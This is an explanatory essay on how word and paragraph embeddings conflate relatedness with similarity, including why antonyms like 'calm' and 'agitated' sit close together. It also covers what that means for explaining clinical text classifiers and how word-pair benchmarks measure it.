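# Relatedness and similarity in word and paragraph embeddings, and what they mean for explaining text classifiers

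## What are word and paragraph embeddings, and how does being related differ from being similar?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text by counting or predicting which words occur near each other, so nobody has to define the words by hand. A paragraph embedding, or paragraph vector, is the same kind of list for a whole passage or document. Embeddings became popular after the software package word2vec appeared in 2013. Machine-learning systems now commonly use them to represent text, including the free text that doctors and nurses type into patient records.

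The method assumes that words that appear in the same contexts have related meanings. Linguists formulated this assumption, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, which both tend to appear near words like *eye* and *examined*. Khattak, Jeblee and colleagues (2019), in *A survey of word embeddings for clinical text*, phrase the hypothesis in terms of "similar or related meanings", but related words aren't always similar in meaning. *Calm* and *agitated* are related, and so are *agitated* and *sleepless*, but a psychiatrist who confused the words in either pair would treat the wrong problem.

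### From a nurse's note to a list of numbers

Suppose a night nurse writes: "Patient agitated overnight, slept badly." The crudest way to make numbers of this is to count words. Take a vocabulary, give every word in it a fixed position, and write in each position how often the word occurs. With a toy vocabulary of seven words (patient, agitated, restless, calm, overnight, slept, badly) the note becomes

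(1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

A count vector (a vector is an ordered list of numbers) does not record word order, hence the name "bag of words". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so the vector is almost all zeros.

Changing *agitated* to *restless* hardly alters the report, while changing it to *calm* reverses half of it. The new vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1), and each differs from the original in exactly two positions. The two changes are the same size in the counts because each word has its own position, which, as *Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* points out, makes every word equally unlike every other.

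Embeddings get round this by describing a word by the words that appear near it. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the idea with counts from Wikipedia. Near *information*, *computer* appears 3,325 times, *data* 3,982 times and *pie* 5 times. For *digital* the counts are 1,670, 1,683 and 5, and for *cherry* they are 2, 8 and 442. The counts for *information* and *digital* follow a similar pattern, while those for *cherry* follow a very different one, so we can learn something about the three words without using a dictionary.

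Word2vec and its relatives replace the long row of counts with a short, dense one of perhaps 50 to 1,000 numbers, any of which may be negative. They arrive at the numbers by training a small model to predict neighbouring words. The price is legibility. In the row of counts, one number meant "how often near *pie*". In a dense embedding, as Jurafsky and Martin put it, the dimensions "don't have a clear interpretation". The embedding of *agitated* might begin 0.21, −1.30, 0.08 and run on for 300 places, and no one could name what the 0.21 measures. A variant of word2vec that goes by the names doc2vec and paragraph2vec produces a list of this kind for the nurse's whole note. (Word2vec gives each word one list wherever it occurs. Later models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, with a fresh list for each occurrence of a word.)

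The usual measure of how close two such lists are is cosine similarity. Picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point; the measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|} = \frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

To compute the cosine, we multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the length of each arrow. Common words have larger counts and so longer arrows, and without the division they would look close to nearly everything. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the Wikipedia counts, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. For the nurse's note, the sum of products is 4 and each arrow has length √5, so the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8, for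 both the *restless* version and the *calm* version.

The name "cosine similarity" can be misleading. The formula measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, which does not necessarily mean that the words or texts they represent have similar meanings. Calling a note "close to *agitated*" means only that the cosine between the note's vector and the vector for *agitated* is high compared with the cosines for other words.

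### From numbers to a label

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "high risk" or "low risk", to a text. *Topic Modeling for Interpretable Text Classification From EHRs* (Rijcken, Kaymak and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical design as two steps. A representation step turns the text into a vector, and a classification step turns the vector into a label.

The classification step need not be complicated. Logistic regression gives each entry $x_i$ of the vector a weight $w_i$, adds up the weighted entries and squeezes the total into a probability:

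$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights and the constant $b$. A support vector machine instead looks for the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. A random forest grows many decision trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote.

In *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) had 834,834 Dutch notes from the psychiatry ward of the University Medical Center in Utrecht, and trained doc2vec on all but the very short ones. They joined the notes from around the start of each admission period into one text and turned each text into 300 numbers. A support vector machine or a random forest then used these numbers to predict whether the patient would be involved in a violent incident over the next four weeks,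 which happened in 425 of 4,280 admission periods. Both did moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) of about 0.79 and 0.78, respectively.

Mosteiro and colleagues also found that the features most often among the forests' ten most important were the patient's age, the number of words in the notes, and five of the embedding's 300 numbers. A ward doctor can interpret age but not an unnamed number from the embedding. Rijcken and colleagues, working with the same notes, describe such numbers as having "unknown semantic meaning". One could try to explain the numbers by finding the words whose vectors lie closest to the note's vector, but how well those words explain them depends on what closeness between vectors reflects.

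### Related or similar

Relatedness is any association in meaning or use between two words. Similarity is likeness of meaning, strongest between synonyms. Budanitsky and Hirst (2006), in *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, treat similarity as a special case of relatedness and borrow an example from Resnik, in which cars and gasoline seem more closely related than cars and bicycles, but cars and bicycles are more similar. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014), in *SimLex-999*, explain a nearly identical example by noting that a car and a bike both have wheels and carry people, whereas a car and petrol only occur together, in the world and in sentences.

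Relatedness and similarity usually increase together, which is probably why people confuse them. Hill and colleagues used a database of word pairs, collected by showing volunteers a cue word and having them write down the first related word that came to mind. They estimated each pair's similarity from its position in WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. Strength of association and similarity correlated at 0.65. But more than a tenth of the pairs scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and *lung* and *disease* were among the lowest, at 0.105. Such pairs are common in clinical notes, where organs often appear next to diseases and diseases next to drugs.

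In *Capturing and measuring thematic relatedness*, Kacmajor and Kelleher (2019) distinguish taxonomic relations from thematic ones. A taxonomic relation holds between things in the same category, which share features and functions, such as *doctor* and *surgeon*. A thematic relation holds between things that play complementary roles in the same event or setting, such as *doctor* and *ward*. A pair of words can have both relations. *Doctor* and *nurse* do, because both are health professionals and they also work together in an operation.

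Clinical text needs a slightly finer division of the relations between words. Jurafsky and Martin define synonyms as words that can replace each other in any sentence without changing whether it is true. The same substitution is a useful test for the other relations.

| Relation | Clinical pair | What connects the two | Effect of swapping them in a note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonymy | *vomit*, *throw up* | (Nearly) the same meaning | The note stays true |
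| Antonymy | *calm*, *agitated* | Opposite ends of one scale | The finding reverses |
| Category | *pneumonia*, *infection* | The first is a kind of the second | True but vaguer in one direction, perhaps false in the other |
| Thematic | *pneumonia*, *antibiotic* | One treats the other | The note turns to nonsense, or to a different subject |
| Symptom co-occurrence | *agitation*, *insomnia* | The same patients often have both | The note reports a different symptom |

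The pair in the last row, agitation and insomnia, is hard to classify. Both are symptoms, so they share a category, as *doctor* and *nurse* do. But they are linked in the records because they occur in the same patients. This link is not strictly thematic, because the two do not play complementary roles in an event. It belongs to a broader group that Kacmajor and Kelleher call non-taxonomic relations, which includes co-occurrence in any sort of context.

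Only the synonyms come through the swap unharmed in both directions. All five pairs are related.

### Why opposites are so alike

Antonyms are linguistically close, even though they feel far apart. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) takes up the linguist Cruse's observation that opposites tend to share many properties and differ saliently along one dimension. For example, a giant and a dwarf are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but they differ in height.

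*Calm* and *agitated* are alike in almost every respect. Both are adjectives that describe a person's state over minutes or hours, both come in degrees, and staff judge both by watching the patient. Either word fits the gap in "patient appeared ___ during the night". They differ only in the level of arousal they describe, so a measure that pools every respect in which two words might be alike will give them a high similarity score. In a newer chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give this as the reason programs have trouble telling synonyms from antonyms, and add that one of the closest words to *up* in an embedding space is often *down*.

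Whether to call antonyms "similar" is partly a matter of taste. Jurafsky and Martin describe them as "otherwise very similar", while Budanitsky and Hirst class them as dissimilar but strongly related. They also complain that "semantic distance" is ambiguous, since antonyms are distant in one sense and close in another. Budanitsky and Hirst's usage is better for clinical purposes, because the one dimension on which antonyms differ is usually what the clinician wants to know.

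Opposites also differ in whether they leave a middle ground. *Dead* and *alive* leave none, so a patient who is not one is the other. Mohammad and colleagues distinguish such pairs from those like *hot* and *cold*, which do leave one. *Calm* and *agitated* seem to belong with *hot* and *cold*, because a patient whom a nurse describes as "not agitated" may be drowsy or mildly on edge rather than calm.

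### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of a classifier's output is faithful if it correctly reports what the output depended on, and plausible if readers find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have one property without the other. Suppose a violence classifier flags a patient mainly because the notes are long. This could happen, since note length was among the features the Utrecht forests used most. An explanation that quoted the word *threatening* from the notes would convince most readers but would be unfaithful.

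Feature attribution is a common form of explanation that scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. With logistic regression on word counts, a natural score for a word is its weight times its count, and the features are words that a clinician can read. *Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor* used the weights of its word-count models in roughly this way. For its neural networks, it used integrated gradients, which scores the words of one document at a time.

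One way to test whether such scores are faithful is to remove the top-scoring features and measure how far the prediction drops, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. There are several other tests, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

A clinician on the morning round might see a flagged patient with a one-line explanation that the note is close to *agitated*. Even if the cosine similarity behind that explanation is correct, the clinician cannot tell whether the patient was agitated, calm, or just awake all night.

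## Why does training place synonyms, antonyms and co-occurring symptoms close together?

Embeddings place *agitated* near *restless*, *calm* and *insomnia* because training uses only information about which words occur near each other, and these four words occur in similar contexts. But antonyms and co-occurring symptoms end up close for different reasons, so a training setting that moves *insomnia* away from *agitated* can leave *calm* as close as before.

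### The distributional hypothesis

The usual source for the distributional hypothesis is "Distributional Structure", a 1954 paper by the American linguist Zellig Harris, who wanted to describe a language purely by which elements occur with which. The textbook example of *oculist* and *eye-doctor* comes from Harris. Brunila and LaViolette point out in *What company do words keep?* (2022) that his example included a third word, *lawyer*, which shares only some of its surroundings with *oculist*. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Sahlgren, *The distributional hypothesis*, 2008).

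Papers on embeddings also cite the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth was writing about collocation, the tendency of certain words, like *agitated* and *ward*, to appear together, which he described as "an order of mutual expectancy". Harris instead compared the surroundings of words that need not appear together, since a writer who has used *oculist* has little reason to add *eye-doctor*. Word2vec computes something close to both relationships.

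Embedding programs also apply the distributional hypothesis in reverse, treating similar distribution as a sign of similar meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* states the hypothesis as similarity in meaning resulting in similarity of distribution, and the converse doesn't follow. Similarly, pneumonia causes coughing, but most people who cough don't have pneumonia. Harris knew this, and one of his examples, which Brunila and LaViolette repeat, is that a person can say "bumped into a pole" after a minor accident or after a chance meeting with an East European.

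Sahlgren defends the broad notion of similarity that results. People rate the similarity of two words quickly and largely agree with each other, even when nobody has defined similarity for them. On this view, distributional models' inability to tell synonyms from antonyms is a problem only for someone who has already decided which relations matter. That seems fair for a linguist describing a language, but a clinician has already decided which relations matter.

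### Skip-gram with negative sampling

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that most later work analyses. The sentence "patient appeared agitated on the ward" can serve as an example.

1. The program gives every word in the vocabulary two lists of random numbers: a word vector, for when the word is at the centre of attention, and a context vector, for when it is a neighbour of some other word.
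2. It moves through the text one word at a time. On reaching *agitated*, it takes the words inside a window, say two on each side, and forms the pairs (agitated, patient), (agitated, appeared), (agitated, on) and (agitated, the).
3. For each real pair it makes *k* fake ones by drawing random words from the vocabulary, for example (agitated, invoice). Mikolov and colleagues found *k* of 5 to 20 useful for small collections of text and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. They drew words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, which gives rare words a slightly better chance.
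4. For each pair it multiplies the word vector by the context vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and squeezes the total into a probability that the pair is real, using $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. It then adjusts both vectors a little, to raise the probability for a real pair and lower it for a fake one.
5. After enough passes through the text, the program keeps the word vectors and usually throws the context vectors away.

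For one real pair, with $w$ for the word vector, $c$ for the context vector and $c_1, \dots, c_k$ for the context vectors of the fakes, training tries to increase

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-w\cdot c_i)$$

*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) shows that the fake word pairs are necessary, because without them the program could get an almost perfect score by making all the vectors identical and long.

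The adjustment in step 4 explains most of what follows. A real pair moves $w$ a small step in the direction of $c$, and a fake pair moves $w$ away from the fake's context vector. So every "appeared agitated" in the notes pulls *agitated* toward the context vector of *appeared*, and every "appeared calm" pulls *calm* toward the same vector. The word vectors of *agitated* and *calm* end up close together because the same neighbours have pulled on both, even though step 4 never compares the two.

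This is only an intuition, and Goldberg and Levy acknowledged its limits. They wrote "We don't really know" when asking why the method produces good word representations.

### What the training converges on

The same two researchers soon had part of an answer. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, collected everything in the training objective that depends on one particular word $w$ and one particular context $c$:

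$$\ell(w,c) = \#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(w\cdot c) \;+\; k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-w\cdot c)$$

Here $\#(w,c)$ is the number of real pairs that join $w$ and $c$, $\#(w)$ is the number that have $w$ as the centre word, $\#(c)$ is the number that have $c$ as the neighbour, and $|D|$ is the total number of real pairs. The first term pushes the product $w\cdot c$ up once for each time the pair really occurs. The second term pushes it down, weighted by the number of times we expect the pair to appear among the fake pairs.

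The two pushes balance where the derivative is zero, which happens when

$$e^{w\cdot c} = \frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{k\,\#(w)\,\#(c)}$$

Taking logarithms gives the result:

$$w\cdot c = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of association much older than word2vec. It is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose that *agitated* is in 1,000 of a million pairs and *appeared* is in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together twice. If they occur together 30 times, the PMI is log 15, or about 2.7, and with *k* = 5 the product settles at 2.7 − log 5, or about 1.1. Brunila and LaViolette suggest that one could read Firth's "mutual expectancy" as PMI.

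The product of a word vector and a context vector therefore measures collocation, but in practice people compare two word vectors. If two words have the same PMI with every context, then $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot c = 0$ for every $c$, and if the context vectors span the whole space, $w_1$ and $w_2$ must be equal. This holds whatever the words mean, so two antonyms that occurred in exactly the same contexts would get the same vector.

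The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough numbers for every product to take its own value. A few hundred numbers are not enough, so training gives priority to fitting the frequent pairs. In Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia, with *k* = 1, the objective was 31% off its best possible value for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% off for vectors of 1,000. The proof also assumes that the fakes are drawn by plain frequency, without the 3/4 power, though Levy and Goldberg say the adjustment is easy.

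Levy and Goldberg then built word vectors without neural training. They computed the table of PMI values, subtracted log *k*, set the negative entries to zero and used the rows as vectors. These vectors did better than word2vec on two tests of word similarity. The closeness of antonyms therefore probably has little to do with neural networks as such, and should appear with any method that describes words by their neighbours.

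### Four words on a ward

As an invented example, suppose a program has counted how often each of four words occurs within a few words of *appeared*, *ward*, *medication* and *sleep* in a small set of psychiatric notes.

| Word | appeared | ward | medication | sleep | Cosine with *agitated* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agitated | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| restless | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.97 |
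| calm | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.98 |
| insomnia | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.54 |

For *calm*, the sum of products is 64 + 42 + 15 + 4 = 125, and the lengths of the two rows are √129 and √126. Dividing 125 by the product of the lengths, about 127.5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the antonym scores higher than the synonym.

*Restless* scores lower than *calm* mainly because of the last column. Nurses write about restless nights and restless sleep, so *restless* appears in some contexts where *agitated* does not. This is less true of *calm*, because nurses use it to answer the same question about the patient as *agitated*. The numbers are made up, so a gap of 0.01 is not evidence, but the example shows that the counts need not rank the synonym first. Converting them to PMI widens the gap, with the cosine with *agitated* becoming 0.85 for *calm* and 0.48 for *restless*.

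*Insomnia* is far from *agitated* only because the window is narrow. If the program counts over the whole note instead, with the same set of notes, *agitated* has the row (8, 6, 9, 8), because a note that describes agitation usually mentions medication and sleep a sentence or two later. *Insomnia* has (5, 5, 9, 10), because the same note also describes how the patient appeared on the ward. Their cosine is 231/237.9, or 0.97, the same as for *restless* in the narrow window.

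### Direct co-occurrence and shared contexts

Sahlgren names the two relations involved. Words have a syntagmatic relation if they occur together, as *wolf* and *hungry* do in "the wolf is hungry". They have a paradigmatic relation if they can fill the same gap, as *hungry* and *thirsty* can. Antonyms can also fill the same gap, as *good* and *bad* do before *news*, another of Sahlgren's examples.

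To show the difference, Sahlgren built two models from the same ten million words of English school texts and looked up the neighbours of *knife* in each. The first model recorded which words occurred in the same stretches of about 150 words. It gave *cut*, *blade* and *spoon*, along with Noni and Nimuk, a boy and a dog from a story whose plot depends on a knife. The second model compared the two words on either side, and gave *hammer*, *shovel*, *pencil*, *hat* and also *spoon*. Insomnia and agitation are related in roughly the same way as Noni and the knife, because they appear in the same texts.

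Skip-gram word vectors reflect shared contexts, but these become harder to distinguish from direct co-occurrence as the window grows, so the vectors may not leave Noni out. If the window covers a whole note, two words that occur in the same notes have almost the same neighbours, and direct co-occurrence becomes shared context. Sahlgren quotes the computational linguist Gerda Ruge's warning that in large contexts "nearly every term can co-occur with every other".

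This is how *insomnia* ends up close to *agitated*. *Calm* would be close to *agitated* even without this, because the two words fit the same gap in the same sentence and so share neighbours whether the window is two words or two hundred.

### What shifts the balance

Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of window size directly in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*. They trained embeddings on Wikipedia with windows from 1 to 15 words, using both skip-gram and CBOW, the other word2vec method, which predicts a word from its neighbours combined. They then correlated the cosines with people's ratings of word pairs. The table gives the relative change in that correlation when the window grew from 2 to 15 words.

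| Ratings | What people judged | Skip-gram | CBOW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLex-999 | Similarity | −20% | −1% |
| SimVerb-3500 | Similarity of verbs | −30% | +6% |
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | Closeness in general | −6% | +13% |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | Closeness in general | +4% | +42% |

The wide window favored relatedness over similarity in both models. With skip-gram, it did so mostly by worsening similarity, whereas with CBOW it greatly improved relatedness and hardly changed similarity on SimLex-999. A reader who saw only the skip-gram results would overestimate the harm, and might see none from the CBOW results alone.

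Hershcovich and colleagues also checked how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same part of speech. For adjectives in skip-gram, the share fell from 66% with a window of 1 to 39% with a window of 15. With a wider window, an adjective like *agitated* would have more nouns like *insomnia* among its nearest neighbours. This can't be the full explanation for the drop on SimLex-999, because both words in each pair are the same part of speech by design. Hershcovich and colleagues leave that question open.

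Word2vec treats the window size a developer sets as a maximum. Goldberg and Levy explain that for each word it picks a random size between 1 and that maximum, so it pairs the word with close neighbours more often than with distant ones. It also deletes many occurrences of very frequent words before it forms the pairs, which brings more distant words inside the window and makes the similarities, in their phrase, "more topical".

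People who build clinical models often want topical similarity, whether or not they think of it that way. *Weakly supervised temporal model for prediction of breast cancer distant recurrence* trained skip-gram embeddings on 92.6 million clinical notes with a window of 30, and *Probabilistic Prognostic Estimates of Survival in Metastatic Cancer Patients* used the same window for its skip-gram embeddings. Both teams chose 30 by trying different sizes and keeping the one that performed best in validation. That is a sensible way to choose a window for predicting recurrence or survival, but a poor one if somebody will later read the nearest neighbours as synonyms.

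Instead of taking all nearby words as a word's context, a program can take only those with a particular grammatical link to it, such as the verb a noun is the subject of. Linguistic DNA's *Distributional Semantics II*, a research project's review of work on Dutch, reports that such contexts were better than plain windows at finding synonyms and words for broader or narrower categories. Plain windows were better at finding members of the same category, like *crow* and *robin*. The absolute numbers were low. In one of the studies, by Peirsman and colleagues, 6.3% of the words with a similar distribution to a given word were synonyms of it, and around 70% had no semantic relation to it at all. Grammatical contexts should help to separate the adjective *agitated* from the noun *insomnia*, but they probably won't do much to separate it from *calm*, which is also an adjective.

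The context vectors that word2vec throws away are useful too. Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, kept them and compared words in two ways. Comparing two word vectors gave a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity ratings in SimLex-999, while comparing one word's word vector with the other's context vector gave 0.34. For thematically related words, which volunteers had produced in response to a cue, the first method gave 0.19 and the second 0.24. This fits Levy and Goldberg's equation, in which a word vector times a context vector measures direct co-occurrence. The differences are modest, but they suggest that embeddings contain some information about which kind of closeness a pair has, and that the usual cosine between word vectors doesn't capture all of it.

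### How paragraph vectors are trained

Le and Mikolov (2014), in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents*, extended word2vec to whole passages with two algorithms.

In distributed memory, every passage gets a vector $d$ of its own, and the program predicts each word from $d$ together with the words just before it. In an experiment on sentences from film reviews, Le and Mikolov used seven preceding words, laid the eight vectors end to end, and predicted the next word:

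$$h = [\,d;\; w_{t-7};\; \dots;\; w_{t-1}\,], \qquad p(\text{next word} = i) = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}, \qquad y = b + Uh$$

Training adjusts the weights in the matrix $U$ and the constants $b$ along with the vectors. The seven words change at every step, while $d$ stays the same for the whole passage. So $d$ learns information that helps with prediction throughout the passage and that the preceding words don't already provide. Le and Mikolov describe it as a memory of the topic, and *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) uses the phrase "global information about the document".

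Distributed bag of words uses $d$ alone, without the preceding words, to predict words drawn at random from the passage. Lau and Baldwin (2016) observe in *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation* that this is skip-gram with a document in place of the centre word.

The program has to do more training to get a vector for a new note, because no formula turns the note's words into one. It freezes its existing weights and word vectors, gives the note a starting vector, and adjusts that vector in small steps until it predicts the note's words as well as it can. Lau and Baldwin found that 500 to 1,000 passes over the new text worked well.

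Wei and Eickhoff (2018), in *Embedding Electronic Health Records for Clinical Information Retrieval*, object that this is slow for large collections and argue that the vector becomes less accurate for long passages because it averages over more windows. They didn't measure the loss of accuracy separately, but if they are right, it would affect the Utrecht violence classifiers, whose input texts each joined many notes.

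### Why "no" and "denies" leave a weak trace

Clinical notes often mention a symptom to rule it out. The notes "denies pain, reports insomnia" and "reports pain, denies insomnia" describe opposite complaints but contain the same four words. In distributed bag of words, the prediction task is therefore the same for both notes, and so is the best vector. Any difference between the vectors the program produces comes only from random sampling.

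Levy and Goldberg's derivation still works if $w$ stands for a whole note instead of a word, so the product of a note's vector and a word's output vector should approach the PMI of the two, minus log *k*. If *no* occurs twice in a 100-word note and makes up 2% of the words in all the notes, its PMI with this note is log 1, or 0, so it doesn't distinguish this note from others. If *agitation* occurs once in the same note and normally makes up one word in 2,000, its PMI is log 20, or about 3. Training therefore moves the note's vector toward the output vector for *agitation*, and moves it just as far if the phrase was "no agitation".

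The deletion of frequent words makes matters worse. Mikolov and colleagues discard each occurrence of a word with probability

$$1 - \sqrt{t/f}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of the text and $t$ is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text, as *no* might, loses about 97 of every 100 occurrences. One that makes up 0.1%, as *denies* might, loses 90. Lau and Baldwin's best settings for distributed bag of words used the same threshold. Some developers of clinical software take care over this. The pipeline in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning* removes common words from the notes but deliberately keeps *no* and *not*.

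Distributed memory does use word order within its short window, and Le and Mikolov count this among its advantages. But little of this benefit reaches the classifier, which receives only $d$. When the program predicts the word after *denies*, *denies* is already part of the input, so storing it in $d$ would help the prediction little. The program learns that symptoms follow *denies* by adjusting the word vectors and the weights, which all notes share.

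Le and Mikolov reported that paragraph vectors had an error rate of 7.42% on judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive or negative, well ahead of every method based on word counts. Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014), in *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, could reproduce this result only when they left the training and test data unshuffled, and they called it invalid. Their own paragraph vectors reached an accuracy of 88.73%. A classifier that used counts of single words reached 88.61%, and adding counts of adjacent word pairs raised that to 91.56%. The comparison is a little unfair to the paragraph vectors, because the counts had weights based on the positive and negative labels. Still, word pairs keep *not* attached to *good*, and the paragraph vectors show no sign of a similar gain from word order.

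Lau and Baldwin's results also support this. They tested both algorithms on finding duplicate questions in 12 online forums, and distributed bag of words, which ignores word order, did as well as or better than distributed memory in 9 of them. The clearest exception was a forum about the English language, where distributed memory scored 0.90 and distributed bag of words scored 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. Questions there are often about grammar, so word order may matter more.

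Giving the negation more weight doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Charagram* (2016) includes a test of a model that represents a phrase by averaging its word vectors. For phrases with *not*, the nearest word was always *not* itself, because its vector outweighed that of the word it modified. An average can move toward *not*, or toward *agitated*, but it has no way to apply one to the other. (Contextual embeddings at least have the means to do so.)

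### What text offers for telling antonyms apart

Ordinary text contains clues that two words are opposites. A nurse might write that a patient "went from agitated to calm", or was "either asleep or agitated" at every check. The patterns "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" make sense only if X and Y differ in a way that matters to the writer. "From agitated to restless" would be an odd way to report a change, and "either agitated or restless" suggests that the writer sees a distinction. So if two words with very similar neighbours often appear together in these patterns, they are probably not synonyms.

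The patterns "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" are better at ruling out synonyms than at identifying antonyms, because they also fit pairs that are not antonyms, such as "from the ward to the clinic" and "either insomnia or agitation". To identify antonyms, a program therefore needs both similar neighbours, which show that the words belong on the same scale, and the pattern, which shows that they sit at different points on it.

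Counting how often two words share a sentence is less useful. Antonyms share sentences more often than chance would predict, partly because people like to contrast things. But symptoms of the same illness also share sentences, so a high count doesn't distinguish an antonym such as *calm* from a symptom such as *insomnia*.

Skip-gram discards most of this evidence. It splits "from agitated to calm" into pairs such as (agitated, from), (agitated, to) and (agitated, calm), without recording the word order or that the pairs came from one phrase. It also deletes most occurrences of frequent words, including *from*, *to* and *or*. To use the patterns, a program has to search for the whole phrase. Otherwise, a developer has to supply the antonyms from a list.

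Searching for phrases needs a lot of text, because any particular pair of words appears in such a pattern only occasionally. *Hot* and *cold* will do so thousands of times on the web. One hospital's notes tend to be short and often skip the connecting words, so a pair like *euthymic* (in normal mood) and *dysphoric* (in low mood) may never appear in such a pattern there.

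## How well do word embeddings separate similarity from relatedness when tested?

Word embeddings separate related words from unrelated ones fairly well, but they barely separate synonyms from antonyms. A single test score can hide this weakness because it covers many word pairs, only some of which are hard.

### How a word-pair test works

Most tests follow the same steps. People rate pairs of words, for example from 0 to 10, and the researchers average the ratings for each pair. The researchers then compute the cosine similarity for each pair and check how far the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the ratings. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ pairs without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair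 $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Using ranks avoids the question of which rating a cosine of 0.7 ought to match.

An invented test with six pairs shows how the score behaves. The ratings are for similarity, so the antonyms get a low one.

| Pair | Rating | Rank by rating | Cosine | Rank by cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *agitated*, *restless* | 8.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
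| *pneumonia*, *infection* | 7.0 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 |
| *agitation*, *insomnia* | 3.0 | 3 | 0.55 | 4 |
| *pneumonia*, *antibiotic* | 1.5 | 4 | 0.50 | 5 |
| *calm*, *agitated* | 1.0 | 5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| *insomnia*, *invoice* | 0.0 | 6 | 0.05 | 6 |

The only mistake is that *calm* and *agitated* come first instead of fifth, which pushes four other pairs down one place each. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/210, or 0.43, but it would be 1 without the antonyms.

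Adding six more unrelated pairs like the last one can raise the correlation even though *calm* and *agitated* still come first. If the cosines put all seven unrelated pairs at the bottom, in an order that has nothing to do with the ratings, the correlation rises to about 0.73 on average. So an embedding can score high on a test with many unrelated pairs without telling an antonym from a synonym.

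### WordSim-353 and SimLex-999

For years the standard test was WordSim-353, which Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2002. Sixteen people rated 353 pairs of words, mostly nouns, for relatedness of any kind. *Journey* and *voyage* got a high rating, and so did *closet* and *clothes*. An embedding that treats the two pairs alike does well on this test because the raters did the same.

In 2009 Agirre and colleagues sorted the 353 pairs by hand into a set for similarity and a set for other kinds of relatedness. The sets have 203 and 252 pairs, which add up to more than 353. Brown, Yee and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range* that pairs neither similar nor related, such as *king* and *cabbage*, went into both. If every pair is in at least one set, 102 pairs are in both and make up about half of the similarity set.

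The split is less helpful than it sounds. Nobody rated the pairs again, so the ratings in the similarity set are still ratings of relatedness. The similarity set also leaves out pairs that are related but not similar, such as *closet* and *clothes*. An embedding that puts such pairs too close together therefore doesn't lose points for it, and the many unrelated pairs raise its score, as in the invented test.

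SimLex-999, by Hill and colleagues, separates similarity from relatedness through its instructions to raters. Raters learned that *cup* and *mug* are similar, while *car* and *tire* are only related, and that antonyms should get low ratings. They followed the instructions well. They rated *quick* and *rapid* high, but not *meat* and *sandwich*, and they rated *tiny* and *huge* extremely low. The dataset has 999 pairs, of which 666 are nouns, 222 are verbs and 111 are adjectives.

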